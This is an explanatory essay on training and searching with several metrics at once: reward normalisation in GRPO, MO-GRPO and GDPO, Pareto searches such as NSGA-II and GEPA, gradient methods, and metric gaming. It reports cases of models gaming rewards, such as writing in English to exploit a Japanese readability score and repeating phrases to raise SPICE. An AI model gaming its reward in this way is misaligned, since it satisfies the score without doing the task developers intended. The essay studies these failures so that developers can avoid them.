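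In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) found that a model trained on SPICE alone wrote long, repetitive and often ungrammatical captions. Its caption for a picture of a fire engine included the words "with a bus on the street in front of a bus". Grammar has almost no effect on a caption's SPICE score as long as software can parse the sentence.

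Liu, Zhu and colleagues concluded from this that a metric is suitable for training only if good captions score highly and high-scoring captions are good. SPICE met only the first condition, which makes this a case of extremal Goodhart.

Repeating a phrase may not hurt a caption's SPICE score, but it makes the wording less like a person's. "Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient Optimization of SPIDEr" therefore gives equal weight to SPICE and CIDEr, a metric that rewards wording similar to people's captions, and calls the combination SPIDEr. The model trained on SPIDEr described one picture without repetition, as a red fire truck on a city street.

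For comparison, they trained another model on a weighted sum of four word-based metrics: CIDEr, BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE. They chose the weights to give the scores similar magnitudes, which doesn't ensure similar spreads. This model beat the SPIDEr model on all four metrics. People then rated captions for 492 images, with three raters for each caption. The raters judged 38% of the captions from a model with ordinary training to be at least "okay". Both models trained on weighted sums did significantly better, and the SPIDEr model beat the word-based one by 4 percentage points (p = 0.014). All three models did far worse than people, 87% of whose captions were rated at least "okay".

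So in this case, two metrics that measured different things made a better target than four that measured similar things. The rating study didn't include a model trained on CIDEr alone, so it is hard to tell how much SPICE contributed. In a later comparison on automatic metrics, *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) found that training on CIDEr or SPIDEr gave the best overall results, but SPIDEr took longer because SPICE is slow to compute.

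### Standardising before or after adding

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that standardises rewards automatically. For each prompt:

1. The model writes a group of answers, for example 16.
2. Each answer gets a reward. With several metrics, developers usually add them up first.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
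4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Step 3 doesn't balance the metrics because it comes after they are added. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that in large groups, the correlation between an uncorrelated metric and the advantage equals the metric's standard deviation divided by the total's. Two such metrics with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. The paper's formula also implies that if these two metrics conflict, with a correlation of −0.5, the one with the smaller standard deviation has a correlation of −0.33 with the advantage, so training would tend to lower it.

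MO-GRPO standardises each metric within the group and then adds them. Both correlations are then 0.71 if the metrics are uncorrelated, and 0.5 in the conflicting case. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, with BLEURT (the neural translation metric) and a readability score as rewards. They also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. As a held-out check, they asked GPT-4o-mini whether it preferred each new translation to the original model's. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

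| Training | BLEURT | Readability | Judge's preference over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability at BLEURT's expense. The readability score penalises difficult Japanese words, and the model learned to avoid them by writing in English.

The judge also preferred MO-GRPO for the two other models, though the result for Qwen2.5-3B is odd. The judge preferred the new translations 88.8% of the time, even though MO-GRPO left BLEURT at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67. The two metrics therefore captured little of whatever the judge liked. Ichihara and colleagues had no human ratings to check the judge's preference against.

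A test on English-to-Chinese translation suggests that repairing a faulty metric can help about as much as rebalancing. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. That share rose to 68.7% after GRPO and fell to 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language reduced it to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO. The judge's preference for GRPO rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. However, someone has to notice the exploit before they can repair the metric, whereas standardising limited the damage even without that knowledge.

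The benefit seems to come from a sensible scale rather than from standardising within each group. When Ichihara and colleagues used fixed means and standard deviations estimated in advance, the model didn't exploit the readability score either. But fixed values may not suit new data.

Giving metrics equal influence can also leave their scores almost unchanged. In another experiment, one reward came from a reward model that tends to prefer long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. With Qwen, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended close to the starting scores, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both metrics matter. That is reasonable, but a developer could have got nearly the same scores without training. In the extreme case, two standardised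 metrics with a correlation of −1 cancel out completely when weighted equally.

### One satisfied metric counts as much as two

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, identifies another problem with adding rewards before normalising them. The model can get the same training signal whether an answer satisfies one metric or two. Suppose the model writes two answers to a question, and each is scored on two pass/fail metrics. If one answer satisfies neither metric and the other satisfies one, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer satisfies both metrics, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71.

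Like MO-GRPO, GDPO standardises each metric separately before adding them. An answer that beats the other on both metrics then gets an advantage of 1.41, and one that beats it on a single metric gets 0.71. GDPO also standardises the sums across the whole training batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds metrics. Some training runs failed without this step.

GDPO keeps more distinctions than GRPO, but not all of them. Suppose two answers satisfy only Metric 1 and a third satisfies only Metric 2. The standardised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on Metric 1, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on Metric 2, so with equal weights each answer's total is zero. GDPO therefore gives no signal in this case, although Liu, Dong and colleagues use it as an example where GDPO gives a signal and GRPO does not.

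Standardising each metric also creates hidden weights. If 8 of 16 answers are correct and 15 are short enough, the standardised gap between passing and failing is 1.9 for correctness and 4.0 for length. This is because standardising divides by the standard deviation, which for a pass/fail metric is smallest when almost every answer passes or almost every answer fails. GRPO would make the two gaps equal. GDPO therefore gives the most weight to rare failures and rare successes, whether or not they matter most to the developer.

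Liu, Dong and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, where a model has to request the right function with the right inputs. They rewarded correctness and following the required format. Averaged over five runs, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format when trained with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. When trained with GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, the model reached 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format. With 3 billion parameters, GDPO's advantage over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

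In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME, a difficult competition exam, were:

| Model | Measure | Original | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
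| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods lost some accuracy on AIME but gave much shorter answers, and GDPO lost less. Across all five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of the 15 comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in 4, and they tied in one. GDPO had fewer answers over the length limit in all 15. Given the hidden weights, we would expect GDPO's advantage to be more consistent on length than on accuracy, because nearly all answers were within the limit for most of the training.

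Other developers have quickly adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026), a system that improves prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) both use it because it keeps distinctions that GRPO loses.

### When one metric is easier to satisfy

Even when the metrics' scales are balanced, a model may improve the easier metric first. In the mathematics experiment, the smallest model learned to keep its answers short within about 100 training steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness fell. Lowering the weight on the easier metric may have little effect unless the cut is large. When Liu, Dong and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always upwards. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly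 relaxed the limit.

The arithmetic of GRPO suggests one reason why weights can have so little effect. If every answer in a group is wrong, the answers differ only in length. Multiplying the length reward by 0.25 then also multiplies its standard deviation by 0.25, and the weight cancels out. (The training recipe included a filter designed to remove uninformative groups, so this may explain little of the result here.)

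Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. In the original sum, a short wrong answer earns one point, as much as a long correct one. With the change, a wrong answer gets 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 2. The new reward equals correctness plus the product of the two metrics, so the model can no longer make up for a wrong answer by being brief.

With this reward, GDPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy to 57.7%, compared with 53.1% under the plain sum and 55.4% before training. The share of overlong answers was 12.3%, higher than the plain sum's 0.2% but far below the original 85.6%. On all five benchmarks, the new model was more accurate than the original and exceeded the length limit less often. GRPO gained less from the same change, reaching 53.3% on AIME with 29.2% of answers too long.

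In the coding experiment, too, the model may still have been able to trade correct results for code that runs without errors. The experiment added a reward for such code, even if it gave wrong results. With GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell on all four benchmarks, for example from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests. The share of test cases passed also fell on all four, though by only 0.2 to 3.3 points.

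### Training on the minimum

Some developers don't allow any trade between rewards. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from a lab at the video company Kuaishou, describes language models that play game characters. After the first stage of training, the models sometimes broke formatting rules, wrote too much or repeated themselves. The lab then trained them with GRPO, using the minimum of three pass/fail rewards:

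- Format: the reply follows all the rules for marking actions and speech.
- Length: the reply has between 1 and 100 characters, not counting descriptions of actions.
- Diversity: no sentence is too similar to one the character has already used.

When each reward is pass/fail, the minimum of the rewards equals their product. A reply gets 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise, so a model can't make up for bad formatting by being concise. A reply that fails one test also gets the same reward as one that fails all three. If every reply in a group fails at least one test, they all get 0, so GRPO gets no training signal from their rewards.

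The minimum therefore works best on a model that already passes fairly often. If a model passes each of three independent tests 80% of the time, about half of its replies pass all three. If it passes each test only 10% of the time, one reply in 1,000 passes all three, and more than 98% of groups of 16 contain no successful reply. The lab avoided this problem by starting from a model that had only occasional faults.

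On the lab's own role-playing benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 81.8 to 98.5 for length and from 85.2 to 94.9 for diversity. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 68.6 to 92.1 and from 85.2 to 93.4. These gains are large, but without a run that used a summed reward, we can't tell how much of them came from using the minimum. The minimum also protects only the metrics it includes. Consistency with earlier parts of the conversation, which the reward left out, fell from 82.4 to 80.5 in the larger model and from 73.2 to 67.5 in the smaller one. The drop may be partly noise, because on a subset of characters from the target game, consistency fell in the larger model but rose in the smaller one, and results varied widely between runs.

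## What changes when the metrics are kept separate during the search?

A multi-objective search compares a group of candidates metric by metric instead of adding their scores together, and aims to end with a set of systems spread along the Pareto front. It can therefore find compromises that no weighted sum would pick, and nobody has to decide how much each metric matters until they can see which systems are available. However, Pareto dominance can't rank two systems when each beats the other on some metric, and with more than a few metrics this can be true of nearly every pair.

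### One generation of NSGA-II

Most multi-objective searches are evolutionary algorithms, which breed new candidates from old ones. The best known is NSGA-II, the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II, which dates from 2002. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, describe how it works. The algorithm keeps a population of fixed size N, and each generation has five steps:

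1. It breeds N offspring by swapping parts between pairs of parents (crossover) and making small random changes (mutation).
2. It pools parents and offspring, which gives 2N candidates.
3. It sorts the pool into fronts. The first front contains every candidate that no other dominates. Without those, the undominated candidates among the rest form the second front, and so on.
4. It fills the next generation one whole front at a time, until it reaches a front that doesn't fit.
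5. From that front, it keeps the candidates with the most space around them.

The measure of space is called the crowding distance. For each metric, the algorithm lines up the members of the front by score. The two at the ends get an infinite distance. Each of the others gets

(next higher score − next lower score) / (highest score − lowest score),

and the algorithm adds up these values over the metrics.

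Suppose N is 4, and the pool contains these eight candidates, with invented scores:

| Candidate | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 1 | infinite |
| B | 80 | 55 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 75 | 60 | 1 | 0.58 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 1 | 1.25 |
| E | 30 | 90 | 1 | infinite |
| F | 70 | 50 | 2 | |
| G | 55 | 65 | 2 | |
| H | 40 | 40 | 3 | |

C's distance, for example, is (80 − 60)/60 + (70 − 55)/60 ≈ 0.58. The first front has five members for four places, so F, G and H drop out, and so does C, which has the smallest distance. A, B, D and E go on to the next generation.

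The same ordering can determine which candidates produce offspring. *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022) describes a tournament version in which the algorithm repeatedly draws two candidates at random and selects the one in the lower-numbered front to produce an offspring, using crowding distance to break ties.

B and C have the highest average of the eight, at 67.5. The algorithm still discards C because B already covers that part of the front. It keeps A and E, which average only 60, because each has the highest score on one metric. A system that exploits a flaw in a metric is kept for the same reason. The speech network that reached a PESQ of 3.82 while sounding worse than unprocessed noise would be on the front of any search that included PESQ, and would stay there until another system beat its PESQ. Keeping the metrics separate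 stops such a system from displacing the others but doesn't remove it.

### Measuring a whole front

To compare two searches, researchers need a number for a set of systems. The usual choice is hypervolume. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, define it as the size of the region of possible scores that the set dominates, down to a reference point. With two metrics this is an area. If the reference point is (0, 0), the hypervolume of A, B, D and E is

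90 × 30 + 80 × 25 + 60 × 15 + 30 × 20 = 6,200.

Each term is a strip of the area. B's strip is 25 points high because it includes only the part above A's score of 30 on Metric 2. Keeping C as well would have raised the total to 6,275.

A set that dominates another always has a higher hypervolume, as *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) explains. Other common measures lack this property. The same paper notes that, assuming the conjecture that P ≠ NP is true, the time needed to compute hypervolume exactly grows faster than any polynomial in the number of metrics. Researchers therefore estimate it by random sampling when there are many metrics.

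The result also depends on the reference point. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) places it below the worst scores on the front by a tenth of the range on each metric. For the first front in the table, that gives (24, 24) instead of (0, 0). This can change which candidate an algorithm drops if it uses hypervolume to decide. Measured from (0, 0), removing C reduces the hypervolume by 75 and removing A reduces it by 300, so the algorithm should drop C. Measured from (24, 24), removing C still reduces it by 75 but removing A reduces it by only 60, so the algorithm should drop A. The reference point in effect sets how much the extreme systems count, so a developer who chose this method to avoid setting weights still makes a similar choice.

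### How many metrics dominance can handle

Suppose 100 systems have independent random scores on two metrics. List them from best to worst on Metric 1. The system in place i is undominated only if it has the best Metric 2 score of the first i systems, and the chance of that is 1/i. The expected number of undominated systems is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2.

With three metrics, the system in place i must be undominated on the other two metrics among the first i systems. The chance of that is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i)/i, and adding these up gives about 14. The same argument extends to any number of metrics:

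| Independent metrics | Expected undominated systems out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 93.8 |

In *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, Ilienko and Jin (2026) show that with n random systems and about 2.9 × ln n metrics, only about one system is still dominated by another. That is about 13 metrics for 100 systems and about 20 for 1,000. Testing more systems therefore does little to make dominance better at separating them.

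Real metrics are rarely independent. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that one of two random systems dominates the other with probability 1/2^(m − 1) on m independent metrics, and that positive correlation raises this probability. On ten independent metrics, it is 0.2%. If every pair of those metrics instead has a correlation of 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, it is 2/11, or 18%. The table is therefore too pessimistic for capability benchmarks, which mostly rise and fall together, and too optimistic for metrics that conflict, such as refusal and over-refusal.

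Allmendinger and colleagues experimented on small artificial problems where each solution was a string of ten binary choices. With two objectives, fewer than 5% of all solutions were on the front. This rose to about half with seven objectives and more than 99% with 20.

When nearly every candidate is undominated, an algorithm that selects by dominance alone comes close to picking at random, as *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) warns. NSGA-II still has the crowding distance to fall back on, but that rewards a candidate for being unusual rather than good. With more than two metrics, it doesn't even do that reliably. Zheng and Doerr give an example with five systems and four metrics (the letters are added here):

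| System | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Metric 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 99 | 101 | 0 | 200 |
| Q | 101 | 99 | 0 | 200 |
| R | 0 | 200 | 99 | 101 |
| S | 0 | 200 | 101 | 99 |
| T | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

T is the only balanced system and has no close neighbour, so a good measure of space should favour it. But its crowding distance is only 0.08, while every other system's is at least 1.98, because the algorithm measures spacing one metric at a time. T lies between P and Q on Metrics 1 and 2, and between R and S on Metrics 3 and 4, so it looks crowded on every metric. This can't happen with two metrics, because sorting a front by one metric also sorts it by the other in reverse.

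Zheng and Doerr prove that this can seriously harm the search, even on a very easy problem. Each solution is a string of zeros and ones, and the metrics count the zeros and the ones in different parts of it. Every solution is on the front, so the algorithm only has to spread out. Earlier work had shown that NSGA-II does this quickly with two metrics. With three or more, it needs exponential time to cover the front, even with a large population, and until then it keeps missing a constant fraction of it. Covering the whole front is a demanding goal, and a team that wants one good compromise doesn't need to do it. Still, the result suggests using a newer algorithm when there are three or more metrics. Zheng and Doerr mention NSGA-III, which replaces the crowding distance with a system of reference points. A later analysis found that NSGA-III doesn't have this problem.

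A much simpler remedy is to round the scores. *Effects of Discretization of Decision and Objective Spaces* (2020) gives the example of two solutions with five costs each, where lower is better: (450, 523, 651, 733, 869) and (453, 510, 621, 703, 870). Neither dominates the other. When the costs are rounded to two significant digits, the second solution ties on the first and last costs and is lower on the other three, so it dominates. Rounding improved NSGA-II's results on 21 of 30 problems with many objectives. It would also help with AI benchmarks because a lead of 0.2 points on a small test may well be noise, and without rounding that lead is enough to keep an otherwise inferior system on the front.

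### Extra objectives when only one matters

Several researchers have claimed that a search with more than one objective can find better solutions even for someone who cares about only one of them. The early evidence comes from *Reducing Local Optima in Single-Objective Problems by Multi-objectivization* (Knowles, Watson and Corne, 2001), which deals with hill climbing, a search that makes small changes to its current best solution and keeps only improvements. Hill climbing gets stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps although better solutions exist elsewhere.

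An invented delivery route shows how a second objective could help a search escape a local optimum. The route has two legs of 50 km each. A small change shortens the first leg to 40 km but lengthens the second to 65 km. An ordinary hill climber rejects the change because the total rises from 100 to 105 km. A search that treats the two legs as separate objectives keeps both routes, because neither dominates the other. If a later change then cuts the second leg to 52 km, the total falls to 92 km. The ordinary hill climber would never have reached this route because it rejected the first change.

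Knowles and colleagues split the single objective into several for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, and for an artificial puzzle with a hierarchical structure. According to *Empirical Study on the Benefits of Multiobjectivization for Solving Single-Objective Problems* (2020), the multi-objective hill climber beat a comparable single-objective one on both. *Helper-objectives* (2004) later added objectives to a genetic algorithm and reported significantly better average results on the travelling salesman problem and on scheduling jobs across machines.

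These results show that the effect exists, but not that developers should expect it. *Multi-objectivization Inspired Metaheuristics for the Sum-of-the-Parts Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) describes the counterargument that splitting an objective can make a problem either easier or harder. Solutions that don't dominate one another form a plateau, which a search can cross to escape a local optimum but can just as easily wander on. The 2020 study also advises using only a few helper objectives at a time, which fits the arithmetic above. The final choice is easy when the objectives add up to the goal, as in the route example, but benchmarks that disagree about a language model don't add up to anything so definite.

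Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim in *AlphaEvolve*, writing that optimising several metrics often improves the result on the one metric that matters. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and good programs go into a database that supplies examples for later prompts. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues suggest that programs which excel on different metrics tend to have different structures, so showing them to the language model leads to more varied proposals.

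In the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the main score was the smallest number of multiplications that a program's method needed. As a second metric, the evaluator recorded how many of the program's random starts reached that number. Two programs that tie on the main score can differ widely on the second, and the more reliable one is probably a better starting point for further changes.

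Novikov and colleagues didn't test the claim, however. They ran ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time, on matrix multiplication and on a geometry problem about packing spheres. Removing any of the components they tested, such as the evolutionary loop, the background information in the prompt or the larger language model, made the results worse. But none of the experiments compared a search on several metrics with a search on one. The claim probably reflects their extensive experience with the system, and they present their explanation as a guess.

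Google's own instructions to users are more cautious. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* recommends secondary metrics because they help the search, but also suggests starting with a single objective, which is easier to understand and debug. It warns that a badly weighted secondary score can take over. For a program that plays matches, it proposes

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible), with w below 1.

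The second term is always less than 1, so an extra win counts for more than any number of points. Points only affect the ranking of programs with the same number of wins. The search therefore gets some of the benefit of a second metric without sacrificing wins for points.

### Choosing prompts by their best examples

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides the controlled comparison that the AlphaEvolve report lacks. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a method for improving an AI system's prompts, or written instructions. It starts with a pool of one prompt and repeats a cycle. In each cycle, it picks a parent prompt from the pool and runs it on a few training tasks. A language model then reads the transcripts and feedback and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on those tasks, GEPA scores it on a separate set of selection examples and adds it to the pool.

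GEPA picks the parent prompt in an unusual way, by treating each selection example as a separate metric. It finds the prompts with the best score on at least one example, removes those that another prompt dominates, and draws the parent from the rest with a probability proportional to the number of examples on which each is best.

Suppose that, out of eight examples, Prompt 1 solves 1 to 6, Prompt 2 solves 1 to 5, and Prompt 3 solves only 6, 7 and 8. A method that always tries to improve the prompt with the best average would keep working on Prompt 1. GEPA drops Prompt 2, because Prompt 1 solves all the same examples plus example 6. It then picks Prompt 1 with probability 2/3 and Prompt 3 with probability 1/3. Prompt 3 has the worst average, but it contains whatever is needed to solve examples 7 and 8.

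With so many "metrics", dominance on its own would largely stop working, but the counting rule keeps the search favouring prompts that do well overall. A prompt that is best on 60 examples is 20 times as likely to be chosen as one that is best on three.

Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. One always picked the prompt with the best average. The other, beam search, kept the four best prompts. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on two tasks that involve searching several documents (HotpotQA and HoVer), one on following instructions (IFBench) and one on protecting private information (PUPA):

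| Rule for picking the parent | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 48.84 |
| Always the best average | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 54.89 |
| Beam search | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 53.95 |
| GEPA | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 61.28 |

GEPA gained 12.44 points over the original prompt, about twice the 6.05 gained by always picking the prompt with the best average, and it did better on all four tasks. Beam search, which kept the four prompts with the best averages, gained only 5.11, so keeping several prompts doesn't by itself explain GEPA's advantage. Those four prompts may all be versions of the same idea, whereas prompts that lead on different examples are more likely to differ.

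This is decent evidence that keeping scores separate during a search can help with a single goal, although it covers only one model and four tasks. It doesn't show what happens when metrics conflict, because all the examples in a task use the same metric and GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score. Agrawal and colleagues note that most of the computation in a run goes to scoring prompts on the selection examples, which GEPA needs to do to find out where each prompt succeeds.

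Another limit is that gains on the selection examples may not carry over to unseen ones. On IFBench, always picking the prompt with the best average left the model 6.5 points below its score with the original prompt, even though the chosen prompt must have scored at least as well on the selection examples. A variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different branches of the search did even worse, at 28.23. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) points out that methods like GEPA assume that gains on the selection examples are informative about performance on unseen ones. Keeping the selection examples separate during the search doesn't make that assumption any safer.

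### Following several gradients at once

The methods so far choose between finished candidates, but a neural network usually improves through gradient descent. A loss measures the network's errors, so lower is better. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the model's parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Two losses have two gradients, which conflict when they point in broadly opposite directions.

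Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient of Loss 1 is (5, 0) and the gradient of Loss 2 is (−2, 1). Their average is (1.5, 0.5). For a small step against this average, Loss 1 falls at a rate of 5 × 1.5 = 7.5, while Loss 2 rises at a rate of −(−2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 2.5. Optimising an equally weighted sum allows this step because the total falls.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) searches for a step that lowers both losses by computing the shortest weighted average of their gradients. Here the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the average is (0.1, 0.7), and both losses fall at a rate of 0.5. Training continues until the shortest average has length zero. At that point the model is Pareto stationary, meaning that no small step lowers every loss at once. The weights change at every step and the developer doesn't set any of them, so they have no control over which compromise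 the training reaches.

In practice, the benefit has been hard to find. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (Chen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) cites two 2022 studies, by Kurin and colleagues and by Xin and colleagues, in which such methods did no better than fixed weights on some benchmarks. Kurin and colleagues observed that MGDA sometimes failed to reduce the training losses as much as fixed weights did. Xin and colleagues found similar training losses but a difference on new data.

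Noise causes part of the first problem. Training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of data, and MGDA uses these estimates to set both the weights and the direction. The length of a noisy average depends on the square of the noise, which doesn't cancel out over many batches, so the weights are systematically wrong. Chen and colleagues' MoDo algorithm uses two independent batches so that the errors cancel.

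MoDo has a setting that controls how quickly the weights can change. At zero the weights stay fixed, and at high values the algorithm behaves like MGDA. Chen and colleagues' main result is a proof that rapidly changing weights follow the conflict-free direction more closely, but can prevent the model from reaching the best possible rate of improvement on new data as the training set grows. This may be because weights that react to every batch also react to accidents of the training data. Careful tuning of the setting can balance the two effects reasonably well, but MoDo then needs tuning just as a weighted sum does.

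Conflicting gradients may also be less of a problem than they seem. In the two-parameter example, the equally weighted step raised Loss 2 but lowered Loss 1 fifteen times as fast as MGDA did. If later steps can bring Loss 2 back down, requiring that no step raise either loss slows training for no lasting benefit.

### Leaving the choice until after training

For a language model, a front made of separately trained systems is expensive. Covering three rewards with weights in steps of 0.1 takes 66 training runs. A method called rewarded soups needs only three. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the same starting model on each reward, then averages the copies' parameters. For two copies with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the combined model is

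θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

and anyone can change λ afterwards without more training. This differs from sending some requests to one model and the rest to the other, because every answer comes from a single blended model. An answer can therefore be a compromise itself. Nothing in the formula guarantees a good one, though. A neural network's behaviour is not a simple function of its parameters, and averaging two good models can produce a bad one. Starting from the same model makes this less likely, but the developer still has to score the blends to find out whether they lie anywhere near the front.

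Whichever method produces the front, someone must still pick one system from it, and the way the software presents the results affects which systems they can pick. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes users receiving the best score on each metric and the program that achieved it. For the candidates in the first table, users would see A and E but not B and D, the two compromises. A user who sees the whole front learns that moving from A to B loses 10 points on Metric 1 and gains 25 on Metric 2, while moving from B to D loses 20 and gains 15. Deciding whether those exchanges are worth making is easier than choosing weights before seeing any of the systems.

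## Does adding more metrics make gaming harder?

Gaming a metric means raising its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. An extra metric makes this harder if its errors differ from those of the existing metrics, and if the combining rule lets a low score on one metric rule out an output that another overrates. Otherwise it may add little protection, or even give the optimiser another easy way to raise the combined score.

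### Independent errors

In the earlier example, one output in 1,000 has a fault that earns it 10 undeserved points, and the highest-scoring of 3,000 outputs almost always has that fault. Suppose the developer adds a second metric that is equally unreliable but overrates outputs with a different fault, which occurs independently of the first.

| Metrics | Rule | Expected goal of the chosen output |
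|---|---|---|
| One | Its score | 0.9 |
| Two, separate faults | Average | 1.2 |
| Two, separate faults | Minimum | 3.5 |
| Two, one fault in ten shared | Minimum | 2.6 |

Averaging hardly helps because each fault still adds 5 points to the average, which is enough to beat every sound output. Taking the minimum works much better because an output needs both faults to get an inflated score, and only one in a million has both.

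The second metric protects less when it shares faults with the first, as the last row shows. If one in ten of the first metric's faults also inflates the second metric, one output in 10,000 can still score falsely high on both. With 30,000 candidates, the expected goal falls back to about 0.9. In this example, the second metric lets the developer search ten times as many candidates before the expected goal falls this far.

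Small, common errors behave in a similar way. If k metrics each have errors with variance v, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the error of their average has variance

v × (r + (1 − r)/k).

If five metrics have independent errors, each with variance v, averaging them cuts the error variance to 0.2v. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging five metrics cuts it only to 0.6v, and adding more metrics can't bring it below 0.5v.

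How much harder extra metrics make gaming depends on how much the metrics' errors overlap, and the overlap is often large when metrics are built from similar data. In the translation experiments, choosing outputs by one neural metric also inflated scores on another.

### Does it help if the metrics conflict?

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, defend keeping metrics that contradict one another. Their main concern is responsible AI, where different definitions of fairness can be mathematically incompatible. Suppose a model flags loan applicants who are likely to default. In Group A, 50% of applicants would default, and in Group B, 20% would. In both groups, the model catches 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags are defaulters. It then wrongly flags 20% of the reliable applicants in Group A but only 5% in Group B. Because the groups default at different rates,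 equal results on the first two measures force unequal results on the third.

Dai and Xiao argue that developers should keep all of the metrics, even when they conflict. Their first two arguments are that each metric represents values that some people hold, and that each captures part of a concept that no single formula covers. These are good reasons to report several metrics, but they have little to do with gaming. Dai and Xiao's third argument is that training on conflicting metrics discourages a model from exploiting any one of them, and they suggest three mechanisms for this effect.

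Conflicting gradients don't generally keep any single objective from dominating training. In the earlier example with two parameters, the gradients conflicted, but an equally weighted step still improved one loss at the other's expense. As evidence that conflict does prevent dominance, Dai and Xiao cite PCGrad, a training method that improved a vision model on two tasks at once. But PCGrad works by removing the conflicting parts of the gradients, so its success suggests that conflict was a problem.

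Conflicting metrics leave many models that are nearly optimal, so developers can choose one that also meets other requirements. But such a large set of acceptable models may include some that game the metrics.

The third mechanism is more convincing. A second metric can penalise a shortcut that the first rewards. Dai and Xiao cite a medical imaging study in which a privacy requirement limited how much a model could memorise about individual patients. Performance fell by 2% on the original test set but rose by 5% on data from another hospital.

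This is the argument from independent errors again, and it doesn't require the metrics to conflict. Two metrics can agree about every good output and still be wrong about different bad ones. Metrics that conflict can also share an error. Refusing more requests tends to improve a model's score on a refusal benchmark and worsen it on an over-refusal benchmark, but if the same language model judges both, a phrase that misleads the judge may raise both scores.

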